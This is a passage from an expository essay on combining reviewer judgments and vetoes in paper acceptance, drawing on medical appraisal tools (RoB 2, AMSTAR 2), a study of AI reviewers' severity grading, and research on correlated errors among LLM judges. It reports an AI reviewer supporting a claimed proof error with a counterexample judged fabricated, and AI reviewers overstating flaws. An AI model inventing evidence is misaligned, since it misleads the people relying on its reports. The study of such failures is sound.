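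A minimum score also hides the reason for a low score. Several small doubts can bring validity down to 3 even if none of them is fatal. The committee can instead ask helpers to list each flaw with a severity grade, and reject any paper with a fatal flaw. If the helper grades the leak in the example paper as fatal, the committee rejects the paper. If the helper grades the leak as major, perhaps because only a few test questions seem to overlap, the paper gets in with its average of 6.67.

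Some rules also reject papers with two or more major flaws, since several serious weaknesses can undermine a claim that would survive any one of them. With the leak graded as major, the example paper would pass unless a helper found another major flaw, such as a missing comparison with the strongest existing method. But the count depends on how helpers divide up their complaints. If the validity helper and the rigor helper both report the leak, one major flaw appears on the list twice, so someone has to merge duplicates before applying the rule.

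A cap limits the overall score of a paper with a serious flaw. Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026), in *pAI/MSc*, describe a system that turns a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper and reviews the draft itself. Its AI reviewer checks for five "hard blockers":

- The introduction states no explicit research questions.
- Key conclusions don't point to any evidence.
- The draft still contains placeholders or unfinished sections.
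- Critical experimental results are missing.
- Formal claims have no proof sketch or record of verification.

Any one of these flaws limits the score to 4, however well written the draft is, and the system sends the draft back for revision. A cap works as a veto only if it is below the cutoff. A cap of 4 would lower the example paper's score from 6.67 to 4, which is below the cutoff, but a cap of 7 would not change it.

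None of the five blockers would catch the leak, though, because they test whether a draft is complete, not whether it is correct. Abdelmoneum and colleagues describe the reviewer's scores as a way to route drafts through the system, and they leave correctness and novelty to people.

All these vetoes are abrupt, so a small change in one score or grade can reverse the decision. ELECTRE, a family of decision methods that Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s, includes a more gradual version. These methods test whether one option is at least as good as another. Each criterion that supports this claim counts in proportion to its weight, but a shortfall beyond the veto threshold on any single criterion defeats the claim, however strong the option is on the others. In ELECTRE III, from the 1970s, the objection grows as the shortfall approaches the threshold.

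Suppose a committee compares the example paper with an imaginary borderline paper that scores 6 on everything. With equal weights, its 9 for novelty and 8 for rigor give it support of 0.67. The committee decides that a shortfall in validity starts to count as an objection at 1 point and becomes a full veto at 3.5 points. The paper falls short by 3 points, so the objection's strength is (3 − 1) / (3.5 − 1) = 0.8. Because this is greater than the support, ELECTRE III multiplies the support by (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.67) = 0.6, giving 0.4. A validity score of 4 would have left the support at 0.67, and a score of 2 would have cut it to 0. The committee could accept papers near the top of this range, reject those near 0, and have a person review the rest.

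### Trials: RoB 2

Medical researchers have long experience with such rules. Summed quality scales can give contradictory answers, as they did for the heparin trials, and the main tools now avoid total scores. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, recommends one of these, RoB 2, for judging the risk of bias in randomized trials. Assessors apply it to one result at a time, so a flaw in how a trial measured pain need not count against its data on deaths.

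The tool covers five domains: randomization, departures from the intended treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting. Assessors answer narrow "signalling questions" in each domain with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". An algorithm then proposes a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk, which the assessors can override.

In the randomization domain, for example, assessors answer whether the order of assignment was random, whether the researchers concealed it until participants had enrolled, and whether differences between the groups suggest a problem. If the researchers did not conceal the assignments, the domain is high risk regardless of the other answers, because staff could have steered healthier patients into one group. If they did conceal them, the order was random and the groups look balanced, the risk is low.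 If they concealed them but the groups look suspiciously different, the algorithm proposes "some concerns". Missing information about concealment counts less than a known failure, so the algorithm proposes high risk only if the groups also look unbalanced, and "some concerns" otherwise.

The overall rule is stricter. The systematic review *Add-On Pharmacotherapy in Schizophrenia* describes it as rating a result high risk if any domain is high risk, low risk only if all five domains are low risk, and "some concerns" otherwise. Under the tool's guidance, "some concerns" in several domains can also justify a high-risk rating if together they substantially lower confidence in the result. This resembles a veto on two or more major flaws, except that it relies on judgment instead of a fixed count.

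Such a rule may leave few trials without a mark against them. In *Enhancement of Vascularization and Ovarian Follicle Survival Using Stem Cells*, a review of six studies, one study was high risk and the other five had some concerns. But reviewers don't have to exclude high-risk trials. They can calculate the combined result with and without them and see whether it changes. A conference can't do this, because it must either accept or reject a paper.

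### Reviews: AMSTAR 2

AMSTAR 2 is a similar tool for systematic reviews, which collect and assess the studies on a medical question. Shea, Reeves and colleagues (2017), in *AMSTAR 2*, advise against adding up its 16 items because a total can disguise critical weaknesses. They instead name seven items as critical:

- a protocol that the authors registered before starting;
- an adequate literature search;
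- reasons for excluding individual studies;
- an assessment of the risk of bias in the included studies;
- appropriate statistical methods for combining results;
- attention to the risk of bias when interpreting the results;
- an assessment of publication bias, which arises when studies with disappointing results remain unpublished.

The number of critical flaws then limits the overall rating.

| Critical flaws | Other weaknesses | Confidence in the review |
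|---|---|---|
| None | None or one | High |
| None | More than one | Moderate |
| One | Any number | Low |
| Two or more | Any number | Critically low |

In practice, most reviews get the lowest rating, critically low. *AMSTAR 2 appraisal of systematic reviews and meta-analyses* (Li, Asemota and colleagues, 2022) gave that rating to 79 of 81 reviews of heart failure research in 11 high-impact journals, according to Shakib and Sadia's *Methodological Quality of Heart Failure Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses* (2026). *Probiotics in Irritable Bowel Syndrome* assessed 27 reviews and rated 18 critically low and nine low. None of the 27 listed the studies it excluded and gave reasons.

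If every review fails an item, that item would not affect a ranking by weighted sum, but this veto would keep every review out of the top two categories.

The choice of critical items also matters. Siemens, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of different rating schemes for the overall confidence of AMSTAR 2*, rated the same 261 reviews of treatments for advanced cancer using three lists of critical items.

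| Critical items | High | Moderate | Low | Critically low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original seven | 12 | 8 | 11 | 230 |
| A different seven | 11 | 11 | 23 | 216 |
| Five | 11 | 21 | 80 | 149 |

The five-item list, which drops the protocol and the list of excluded studies, moved 81 reviews out of the bottom category. Most of them rose only to "low", which still means one critical flaw, so a committee that rejected every review with a critical flaw would still reject them. It would reject 88% of all reviews under the five-item list, compared with 92% under either seven-item list.

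Lorenz, Matthias and colleagues (2019), in *AMSTAR 2 overall confidence rating*, asked whether the tool cannot tell reviews apart or simply requires high quality. Two of its developers, Beverley Shea and David Henry, defended its standards in the BMJ's *All rapid responses*, where readers had objected that few reviews report a protocol. They replied that it is not excessive to ask reviewers to write down the question, search strategy and selection criteria in advance. They added that a list of excluded studies is important because it lets readers work out how the exclusions affected the results. But they accepted that some shortcomings, such as searching without an information specialist, don't invalidate an otherwise good review.

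Siemens and colleagues consider it useful for a tool to tell reviews apart, but think valid quality requirements should determine which items are critical, not the wish for an even spread of ratings. That seems right, since a field in which most reviews are poor should get mostly poor ratings. But the ratings alone can't show whether the field is that poor. To find out, someone would have to check whether reviews with critical flaws reach wrong conclusions more often than the others.

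The items also differ in how directly they bear on the truth of a review's conclusion. Using the wrong statistical method can make the conclusion false, while failing to publish a list of excluded studies only makes it harder to check. AMSTAR 2 treats both as critical, and assessors must count anything a review doesn't report as a failure. This is reasonable for a doctor deciding how far to trust a review, but a conference that copied the rule would reject sound papers for incomplete reporting, which authors can often fix in a week.

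Shea and colleagues partly allow for this. They say that a critical flaw may turn out not to be fatal if further information, for instance from the review's authors, shows that the assessor's answer was wrong. They also offer their list of critical items as a suggestion and ask users to settle their own before they start. Some users also change the rules. A Nordic version, *AMSTAR2-NNR*, allows two non-critical weaknesses in a review with high confidence, but gives the lowest rating to a review with one critical flaw and more than two other weaknesses. Two assessors could therefore agree about everything in a review and still rate it differently.

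### AI reviewers and decisive flaws

In medicine, trained people decide whether a critical flaw is present. An automated system would leave that decision to a model. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) tests how well AI reviewers grade the flaws they report. It uses 48 papers on AI safety and alignment from ICLR 2026, NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2025, half accepted and half rejected. The official reviews raised 670 concerns, and the area chairs treated 79 of these as decisive blockers, meaning reasons for rejection.

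Jin ran four public reviewing systems, two of them with two different models, in six configurations total. One uses a single prompt, and another, the reviewer from the 2024 version of the AI Scientist, revises its own review. OpenAIReview works through a paper in stages, and MARG divides the work among several agents. Each configuration reviewed every paper three times. Language models then split the official and AI reviews into separate concerns, graded their severity and matched those that described the same problem. They marked an AI concern as decisive if the review presented it as a reason to reject the paper.

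The false decisive rate is the share of all AI concerns on accepted papers that the review wrongly treated as decisive. Jin assumes that an accepted paper has no decisive blockers, so a decisive flag on one counts as false unless it is for a real problem that the authors had promised to fix but hadn't fixed in the version under review. For rejected papers, precision is the share of decisive flags that match one of the area chair's decisive blockers.

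| Configuration | False decisive rate, accepted papers | Decisive share of concerns, rejected papers | Precision, rejected papers | Decisive blockers found | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, Claude Opus | 49% | 52% | 33% | 68% | 97% |
| AI Scientist, Claude Opus | 36% | 37% | 36% | 65% | 92% |
| OpenAIReview, Claude Opus | 37% | 40% | 17% | 22% | 65% |
| Single prompt, GPT-4o | 25% | 34% | 32% | 26% | 36% |
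| AI Scientist, GPT-4o | 55% | 60% | 36% | 37% | 96% |
| MARG, GPT-4o | 10% | 21% | 18% | 31% | 21% |

The false decisive rate ranged from 10% to 55%, and precision never rose above 36%. The single-prompt reviewer with Claude Opus found more than two thirds of the decisive blockers. But it treated about half of its concerns as decisive whether the area chair had accepted the paper or not, so its decisive flags help very little in choosing which papers to reject.

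These rates are per concern, but a veto applies to the whole paper. MARG raised about 11 concerns per accepted paper, so even its 10% rate means about one false decisive flag per paper. The single-prompt reviewer with Opus averaged more than five. A rule that rejects a paper for any decisive flag would probably reject most accepted papers under most of these configurations.

Three of the configurations did reject nearly all of them. They also rejected between 93% and 99% of the papers that the conferences had rejected, and their overall accuracy was 50.7%, about the same as guessing. The more lenient configurations made the opposite mistake more often. MARG accepted 58% of the rejected papers, and the single-prompt reviewer with GPT-4o accepted 49%. No configuration judged more than about 60% of the papers correctly.

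A reviewer can find a real problem and still overstate its severity. An official reviewer of one accepted paper noted that the paper had not formally validated the estimator behind its main metric, a moderate concern that the area chair considered resolved. The single-prompt reviewer with Opus found the same weakness but treated the missing evidence as an error, writing that the estimator does not approximate the quantity it is supposed to measure. Jin's procedure graded that claim as fatal.

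Selecting the most serious concerns doesn't solve the problem. When Jin kept only the three most severe concerns per accepted paper, about 90% of the concerns from the two strict Opus configurations were decisive. MARG's share of decisive concerns rose from 10% to 28%, which suggests that its overall share was low partly because it listed many minor complaints.

### How the verdict depends on the reading

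The accept and reject figures are less certain than the rates for individual concerns because only the AI Scientist's reviewer states a decision. For the other systems, Jin had a model infer a verdict from each review and treat unclear cases as rejections. To see how much this mattered, Jin had two other models, Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 Pro, read all 288 reviews from the first run in two further ways. In one, a tone reading, each model judged what the review as a whole seemed to recommend.

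The alternative was a gate rule, which combines two of the vetoes described earlier. A model sorts each major or fatal concern into categories such as a mismatch between claims and evidence, unfair baselines, invalidity or lack of novelty. The rule rejects the paper if any concern is fatal, or if at least two major concerns fall into the categories that count as fundamental. If neither condition holds, it accepts the paper when the review contains a positive sign and otherwise labels the case ambiguous.

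The table gives the share of the 24 accepted papers that came out as accepted under each reading. Where there are two figures, there is one for each model.

| Configuration | Unclear means reject | Tone | Gate rule | After human checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, Claude Opus | 0% | 4%, 42% | 0%, 0% | 0% |
| AI Scientist, Claude Opus | 4% | 4%, 4% | 0%, 0% | 0% |
| OpenAIReview, Claude Opus | 29% | 29%, 50% | 4%, 12% | 33% |
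| Single prompt, GPT-4o | 62% | 100%, 92% | 46%, 50% | 83% |
| AI Scientist, GPT-4o | 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 12% | 0% |
| MARG, GPT-4o | 58% | 58%, 67% | 8%, 38% | 33% |

Depending on how its reviews are read, the single-prompt reviewer with GPT-4o accepted anywhere from 46% to 100% of the accepted papers. Its tone was usually favorable, but under the gate rule most of the praise had no effect and the decision depended on how severe the complaints were. Both configurations of the AI Scientist's reviewer look harsh under every reading.

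The gate rule is the closest thing in the study to a test of an automatic veto, and it did badly. It did not accept more than half of the accepted papers in any configuration, although some of the rest were ambiguous rather than rejected. The two models also applied the same written rule differently, because sorting concerns into categories still takes judgment. Using MARG's reviews, one model accepted 8% of the accepted papers and the other 38%. These reviews were especially hard to read because they contained leftover messages between MARG's agents.

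A person then checked 54 cases in which the models or methods disagreed, and agreed with the gate rule in 84% of the 25 cases with a clear verdict. This supports using the rule to work out what a review implies, but it doesn't show that the rule makes good decisions, because the person was interpreting the reviews, not judging the papers.

### How far the results go

Jin describes the study as a pilot. It covers 48 papers from one field, chosen because their area chairs had given clear reasons, and the results may differ for borderline papers. GPT-4o is an old model and the reviews with Claude Opus date from early 2026, so newer models may grade severity better. For three of the four systems, the severity grades came mostly from Jin's own procedure rather than from the reviewers, so the rates are approximate.

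The most important limitation is that area chairs' decisions are used as the standard. An area chair can miss a fatal flaw, and the NeurIPS experiments showed how much decisions vary between committees. Some of the decisive flags counted as false may therefore be correct. In an audit of 200 AI concerns that matched nothing in the official reviews, many seemed legitimate. But for missed flaws to explain the worst results, area chairs would have had to miss about five decisive ones in a typical accepted paper, which is hard to believe. The AI reviewers also read the final versions of the accepted papers, after authors had a chance to fix problems, but the original versions of most of the rejected ones. That should have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

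### Making a veto safe to use

A veto needs a written definition of severity, so that "fatal" means the same thing to every helper. Jin's definitions are a good starting point:

- **Fatal:** If real, the flaw invalidates the central claim or makes the results impossible to interpret, as with leaked test data or an error in a core proof.
- **Major:** The flaw substantially undermines a central claim, but a revision might fix it, as with a missing critical baseline.
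- **Moderate:** The flaw weakens the paper but leaves its core contribution standing.
- **Minor:** Fixing the flaw would improve the paper without affecting its claims.

The words "if real" separate how bad a flaw would be from how likely it is to exist, which are easily mixed up in a single grade. The leak in the running example would be fatal, but the helper is unsure that it happened. A helper should judge the two separately, and only a flaw that is both fatal and well supported should trigger a veto. Jin applied the definitions to finished reviews, so the study doesn't show how much AI reviewers would improve if they had the definitions from the start.

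The helper should also have to give evidence that someone else can check. In one of Jin's examples, OpenAIReview objected that a paper reported a safety score of 55.0% for one model, although the paper's own counts implied at least 64.2%. Anyone with the paper can repeat that calculation. A precise objection is easier to check than a vague one, but it isn't more trustworthy until someone has checked it, because specific evidence can be made up. The same system claimed to have found an error in a proof in another paper, a conference spotlight, and supported the claim with a numerical counterexample that Jin judged to be fabricated.

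For that reason, a second check should come before the veto takes effect. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, has a language model compare each reported flaw with the paper and discard those that are invalid or invented. Only the remaining flaws are graded as critical or minor. The check should also look for whether the paper already fixes the flaw. Jin's AI reviewers still rated the problems they raised as fatal or major between 34% and 70% of the time when the area chair considered them resolved and the fix was visible in the paper.

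Suppose a helper reports a fatal flaw in 30% of sound papers and 80% of flawed ones. If a second checker confirms a third of the false reports and 90% of the true ones, a veto that requires confirmation rejects 10% of sound papers and still catches 72% of flawed ones. The benefit shrinks if the checker tends to misread papers in the same way as the helper, so a person or a different model is a better choice. Authors can also help, since they know their work best and are motivated to find mistakes in the objection. The system that Abdelmoneum and colleagues built continues a project even after a finding that its claim is already known, but it must reformulate the claim or show how it differs from the earlier result.

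In the running example, the committee can check whether the leak is fatal by removing the test questions that appear in the training data and recalculating the gains. If the gains disappear, the committee should reject the paper despite its 9 for novelty. If they remain, the leak wasn't fatal, and the committee should raise the validity score before averaging it with the others. If nobody can run this check before the deadline, the committee has only a suspicion that the flaw is fatal, and it has to weigh the chance that the paper is sound against the harm of accepting it if it isn't.

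## How errors build up over many checks

A reviewing system may run ten or twenty checks on a paper. If one failed check is enough to reject it, each added check gives a sound paper another chance to be rejected by mistake.

### Requiring every check to pass

Suppose each check wrongly fails a sound paper with probability *a*, its false alarm rate. The paper then passes one check with probability 1 − *a*. If the checks make their mistakes independently, it passes all *k* of them with probability (1 − *a*)ᵏ, so the chance that it fails at least one is

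1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ

With *a* at 5%, ten checks reject 40% of sound papers and twenty reject 64%. Fourteen are enough to reject more than half.

A committee can work backward from the total false rejection rate it is willing to accept. If that total is *T* over *k* checks, each check needs a false alarm rate of 1 − (1 − *T*)^(1/*k*). For a total of 10%, the rate per check is about 1.05% with ten checks and about 0.53% with twenty.

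To show with 95% confidence that a check's false alarm rate is below 1.05%, a developer needs to test it on about 285 sound papers in a row without a false alarm. Testing it on 100 sound papers without a false alarm shows only that the rate is below about 3%, and ten checks with a 3% rate would together reject 26% of sound papers.

### Comparing rules on ten checks

The rule also has to reject flawed papers. Suppose a paper has one fatal flaw, only one of the ten checks tests for it, and that check misses it 20% of the time. The other nine checks still have a 5% chance each of a false alarm.

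If any failure leads to rejection, the flawed paper gets in only when the relevant check misses the flaw and the other nine all pass. That happens 0.2 × 0.95⁹ = 12.6% of the time, so the rule rejects the paper about 87% of the time. About 7 of those 87 percentage points come from cases where the relevant check missed the flaw but another check raised a false alarm. In those cases the decision is right by luck, and the authors receive a wrong explanation.

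Requiring two failed checks to reject a paper cuts false rejections to 8.6%, but it also means the flaw is caught only 31% of the time. Even when the relevant check finds the flaw, the paper is accepted unless another check gives a false alarm.

An equal-weight average does even worse. Suppose there are ten checks, a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the committee accepts papers that average at least 80%. This rule rejects a paper only if it fails at least three checks, so a paper that fails only the check for its fatal flaw averages 90% and is accepted.

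The table adds three ways to reduce false rejections without letting a real failure go unpunished.

| Rule | Sound papers rejected | Papers with one fatal flaw rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 40% | 87% |
| Two or more failures | 8.6% | 31% |
| Average below 80% | 1.2% | 5.9% |
| Any failure, with stricter evidence for each | 10% | 61% |
| Any failure that a second checker confirms | 15% | 76% |
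| Any failure among three checks for fatal flaws | 14% | 82% |

In the row for stricter evidence, each check's false alarm rate falls to 1.05%. If suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width for sound and flawed papers, this raises the share of missed flaws from 20% to 43%. The next row uses the second checker from the earlier veto example, which confirms a third of false alarms and 90% of real flaws. In the last row, only three checks can veto, one of which looks for the flaw in question, and the other seven are used for scoring.

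All three do much better than counting failures. Restricting the veto looks best here, but it depends on knowing in advance which checks can reveal a fatal flaw.

### When the checks make the same mistakes

These figures assume that the checks make mistakes independently. In practice, an oddly organized appendix might cause several checks to make mistakes at once. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of sound papers, the false rejection rate under the any-failure rule is 5% when they all fail the same papers and 50% when no two fail the same paper. A developer therefore can't work out the total from the individual rates, and has to run the whole set on sound papers and count how many fail at least one check.

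The combined false alarm rate can't exceed the sum of the individual rates, so ten checks with a false alarm rate of 1% each reject at most 10% of sound papers, however their errors overlap. If the checks were independent, each could have a rate of 1.05% for the same 10% total, so the 1% limit is only slightly stricter.

When false alarms overlap, a rule that rejects on any failure rejects fewer sound papers, but a rule that averages the checks rejects more, because a sound paper that fails one check tends to fail others too. With complete overlap, the 80% cutoff would reject 5% of sound papers instead of 1.2%.

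Overlapping misses defeat the purpose of having several checkers look for the same flaw. Three independent checkers that each miss 20% of flaws would all miss a given flaw 0.8% of the time. If they have the same blind spots, they would all miss it 20% of the time, as often as one checker alone.

### How often different models share an error

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so using a different model for each checker doesn't make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42%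 and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models, even after the analysis accounted for company.

Two accurate models also agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure agreement beyond chance:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

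If two checkers are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they should both be right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of papers. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91%, the measure is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full version also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with similarly accurate models from other developers and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes.

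Kim and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers. After controlling for accuracy, they found that every judge still gave higher marks to models that resembled it. Their explanation is that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself. An AI reviewer may likewise accept a false claim because it shares a misconception with the model that wrote the paper.

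Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At an 8% error rate, that correlation means that when one model is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a legal question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

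Correlation limits how much each additional checker contributes. If *n* checkers are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, averaging their answers reduces noise as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent checkers. For the three models that Hossain and colleagues tested, this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 1.8.

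*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Together, the nine models amounted to 2.2 effective votes. They all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the models had erred independently. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the number of effective votes, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9.

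Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and many of the items were ambiguous. But the figure was only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a separate benchmark with definite answers.

Less similar checkers are available, but they tend to be weaker. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open models. The small models were wrong about a third of the time, though, so letting one overrule a leading model would often replace a right answer with a wrong one.

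It may also be possible to correct for shared errors statistically. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses the pattern of scores to separate an item's quality from other influences on the judges, such as a shared preference for long answers. The method reduced error by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. By default, however, one version assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share, so it could mistake length for quality if they all respond more strongly to length. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when this assumption is in doubt.

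All these studies measure errors on the same question. A reviewing system often checks a paper for several different problems, and the errors of those checks may overlap much less. A correlation of 0.56 between the errors of two models that look for leaked test data doesn't imply the same correlation between the errors of a check for leaks and a check for weak baselines.

### What repeating a check can fix

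Running the same check several times removes only errors that change from run to run. Suppose a helper has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it reads any sound paper. If it reads each paper three times and the majority decides, the false alarm rate falls to

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

Ten such checks would reject only 7% of sound papers under the any-failure rule, instead of 40%. But if the helper always misreads the same 5% of papers, perhaps because it doesn't understand a common notation, it will make the same mistake in all three readings, and the false alarm rate will stay at 5%.

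Real models fall between these extremes. If a model's errors on repeated runs have correlation ρ and variance σ², the variance of the average error over *m* runs is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*m*

More runs shrink only the second term. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated ρ for juries whose votes all came from one model, at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Even unlimited runs would therefore remove at most about 6% of the error variance for Qwen3 and about a third for MiniMax.

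Agreement between repeats can make a check look more reliable than it is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single judge's verdicts were 86% consistent across repeated trials, but different judges agreed only 76% of the time. A preference for whichever answer comes first could also survive averaging over repeats of the same prompt. Swapping the order of the answers would address that bias directly.

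### What testing research found

Examiners also have to choose between requiring a pass in every part and adding up the marks. Douglas and Mislevy (2010), in *Estimating Classification Accuracy for Complex Decision Rules Based on Multiple Scores*, developed a way to estimate how accurate either rule is. Their method uses the observed scores and the reliability of each test to estimate how scores would be distributed without measurement error. It then simulates scores with error, applies the same pass rule to the error-free and simulated scores, and counts how often the two decisions match. Douglas and Mislevy applied it to the GED, a set of tests for people without a US high school diploma, and found that how scores are combined can greatly affect how accurate the decision is.

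In earlier simulations, reported in *A General Method for Estimating the Classification Reliability of Complex Decisions*, Douglas (2007) found that adding the scores worked well under almost all conditions, while the results for other rules varied more. Adding works well because errors partly cancel. If three parts have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 mark, the error in their average has a standard deviation of about 0.58. When candidates must pass every part, one unlucky result is enough to fail them.

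This is a good argument for averaging when strength in one part can reasonably make up for weakness in another, but it doesn't undermine the case for a veto. The method only measures whether errors in the scores change a decision, so it can't show whether the rule is sensible. Averaging could accept a fatally flawed paper every time and still count as perfectly accurate, because the paper's error-free scores would also average above the cutoff.

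When few candidates deserve to fail, a rule that requires them to pass every part can fail more competent candidates than incompetent ones. Medical students at Heidelberg University had to pass two written exams and a practical exam separately. In *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015) applied Douglas and Mislevy's method to the results of 147 students and estimated that 2.3% were below the required standard in at least one part. The rule would fail 83% of these students and only 3.5% of the competent ones. But there were so many more competent students that only 36% of those who failed would be below the standard.

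Suppose fatal flaws are rare, and 10 of 100 papers have one. With the error rates used above, rejecting every paper that fails any of ten checks would remove about 9 of the flawed papers and 36 sound ones, so only one rejection in five would be correct. Applying the same rule to only three checks would remove 8 flawed papers and 13 sound ones.

Repeated attempts make wrongful rejections rarer and wrongful acceptances more common. Heidelberg's students could retake each exam twice. If they learned nothing in between, more than half of those below the standard would pass, while the share of competent students who failed would drop to 0.2%. Authors can also resubmit a rejected paper elsewhere, and an automated system can revise its draft until the checks pass. A flawed paper with a 12.6% chance of getting past ten checks has a 33% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts,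 even if nobody fixes the flaw. New attempts raise that chance much less if the check for the flaw makes the same error every time.

### Splitting a review comment into premises

A comment in a review can itself be wrong, for example when it says that a paper lacks an experiment that is in the appendix. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseCheck*, describe a system that looks for such errors by splitting each comment into narrower claims and combining the results:

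1. A language model rewrites the comment as one to six premises, including unstated ones. It doesn't see the paper.
2. A cheaper model called Jev decides whether each premise is about the paper or about general knowledge. Jev doesn't write text, but returns the probability that a statement is true.
3. Jev reads the paper and gives each premise a probability of being true.
4. The comment's score is the lowest of these probabilities.

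Suppose a reviewer writes that the example paper's gains come from leaked test questions. The comment's premises might be that the training data includes web pages from May, that the test questions were online in April, and that the paper doesn't report removing them. If an appendix does report removing them, the three premises might get probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.05. The lowest is 0.05, so the system flags the comment as likely wrong. Averaging the probabilities would give 0.63 and hide the false premise.

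Song and colleagues compared this with a single overall judgment. GPT-5.5 reads the paper and the comment, then estimates whether the comment's main criticism is factually correct. Their benchmark has 9,267 comments on 217 papers, with labels from expert annotations. AUC here measures how well the scores separate comments with factual errors from correct ones.

| Reviews | Comments with a factual error | AUC, one overall judgment | AUC, PremiseCheck | Cost of PremiseCheck relative to one judgment |
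|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 4.8% | 0.632 | 0.630 | 51% |
| Machine learning | 21% | 0.669 | 0.687 | 47% |
| Natural science | 2.5% | 0.678 | 0.675 | 47% |

The two approaches were about equally accurate, but neither was very good, since random scores would give 0.5. The comparison is imprecise outside language processing. For the machine learning reviews, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.094 in favor of the single judgment to 0.117 in favor of PremiseCheck.

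Splitting comments into premises helped the weaker model much more than the stronger one. Jev did no better than chance on whole comments about language processing papers, but reached 0.630 when it checked their premises. GPT-5.5 scored 0.627 on the same premises, slightly below the 0.632 it scored with a single judgment, and checking premises cost three times as much. Splitting was therefore useful mainly because it let a cheap model do most of the reading.

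The lowest-score rule also makes the system vulnerable to false alarms. When Song and colleagues replaced Jev with MiniCheck-7B, a small fact-checking model, the AUC fell from 0.630 to 0.540. Among premises that didn't claim the paper had left something out, MiniCheck gave 25.5% a probability below 0.3, compared with 11.2% for Jev, and many of these low-scoring premises were correct. Comments on language processing papers had 3.3 premises on average, so if these low-score rates applied to every premise independently, a typical comment would have a 62% chance of at least one such score with MiniCheck and 32% with Jev. MiniCheck's AUC was higher, at 0.595, when it judged each comment as a whole.

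Many of Jev's false alarms came from faulty premises, written before it read the paper. Three annotators examined 50 correct comments that had received very low scores, all about language processing papers, and traced 29 of the mistakes to the premises. In those cases, the language model had added something the reviewer didn't say, referred to the wrong thing, or made the claim too vague. Jev could then correctly reject a premise the reviewer had never asserted.

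Asking Jev about each premise in several ways helped only when the question changed in substance. Averaging eight versions of "does the paper support this?" left the AUC at 0.630, while averaging eight versions of "does the paper contradict this?" raised it to 0.676. Asking about support also penalizes true premises that the paper doesn't mention, and rewording the question doesn't remove that error.

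Whether the lowest score works better than the average depends on what counts as an error. In a test on machine learning reviews with an earlier version of the premises, switching from the lowest score to the average lowered the AUC for factual errors from 0.618 to 0.594. When the labels also counted errors of judgment, such as treating a trivial problem as important, the average did slightly better (0.547 versus 0.533). A single false premise can make a comment factually wrong, but whether a concern matters often depends on several considerations. On natural science reviews, GPT-5.5's overall judgment also did better than PremiseCheck when the labels included errors of judgment (0.578 versus 0.535).

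The overall judgment and PremiseCheck make different enough mistakes that combining them helps. When each method checked all the comments in a language processing review together, the overall judgment had an AUC of 0.678 and PremiseCheck had 0.690. Averaging their rankings raised the AUC to 0.715.

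## When a model or a panel makes the final call

If three reviewers each judge a paper on validity, novelty and rigor, a committee has nine verdicts to combine. It can settle each criterion and then apply its rule for acceptance, or it can let each reviewer decide and then combine the three decisions. The order can reverse the outcome under vetoes or majority votes, but it makes no difference under weighted averages, because the average of three weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the three averages.

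### The doctrinal paradox

Suppose a conference accepts a paper only if it passes all three criteria, and the reviewers vote as follows.

| | Valid? | New? | Rigorous? | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Three reviewers might all reject a paper, one for validity, one for novelty and one for rigor. Each criterion would still get two passing votes out of three, so a committee that votes on each criterion separately would accept the paper even though every reviewer rejected it.

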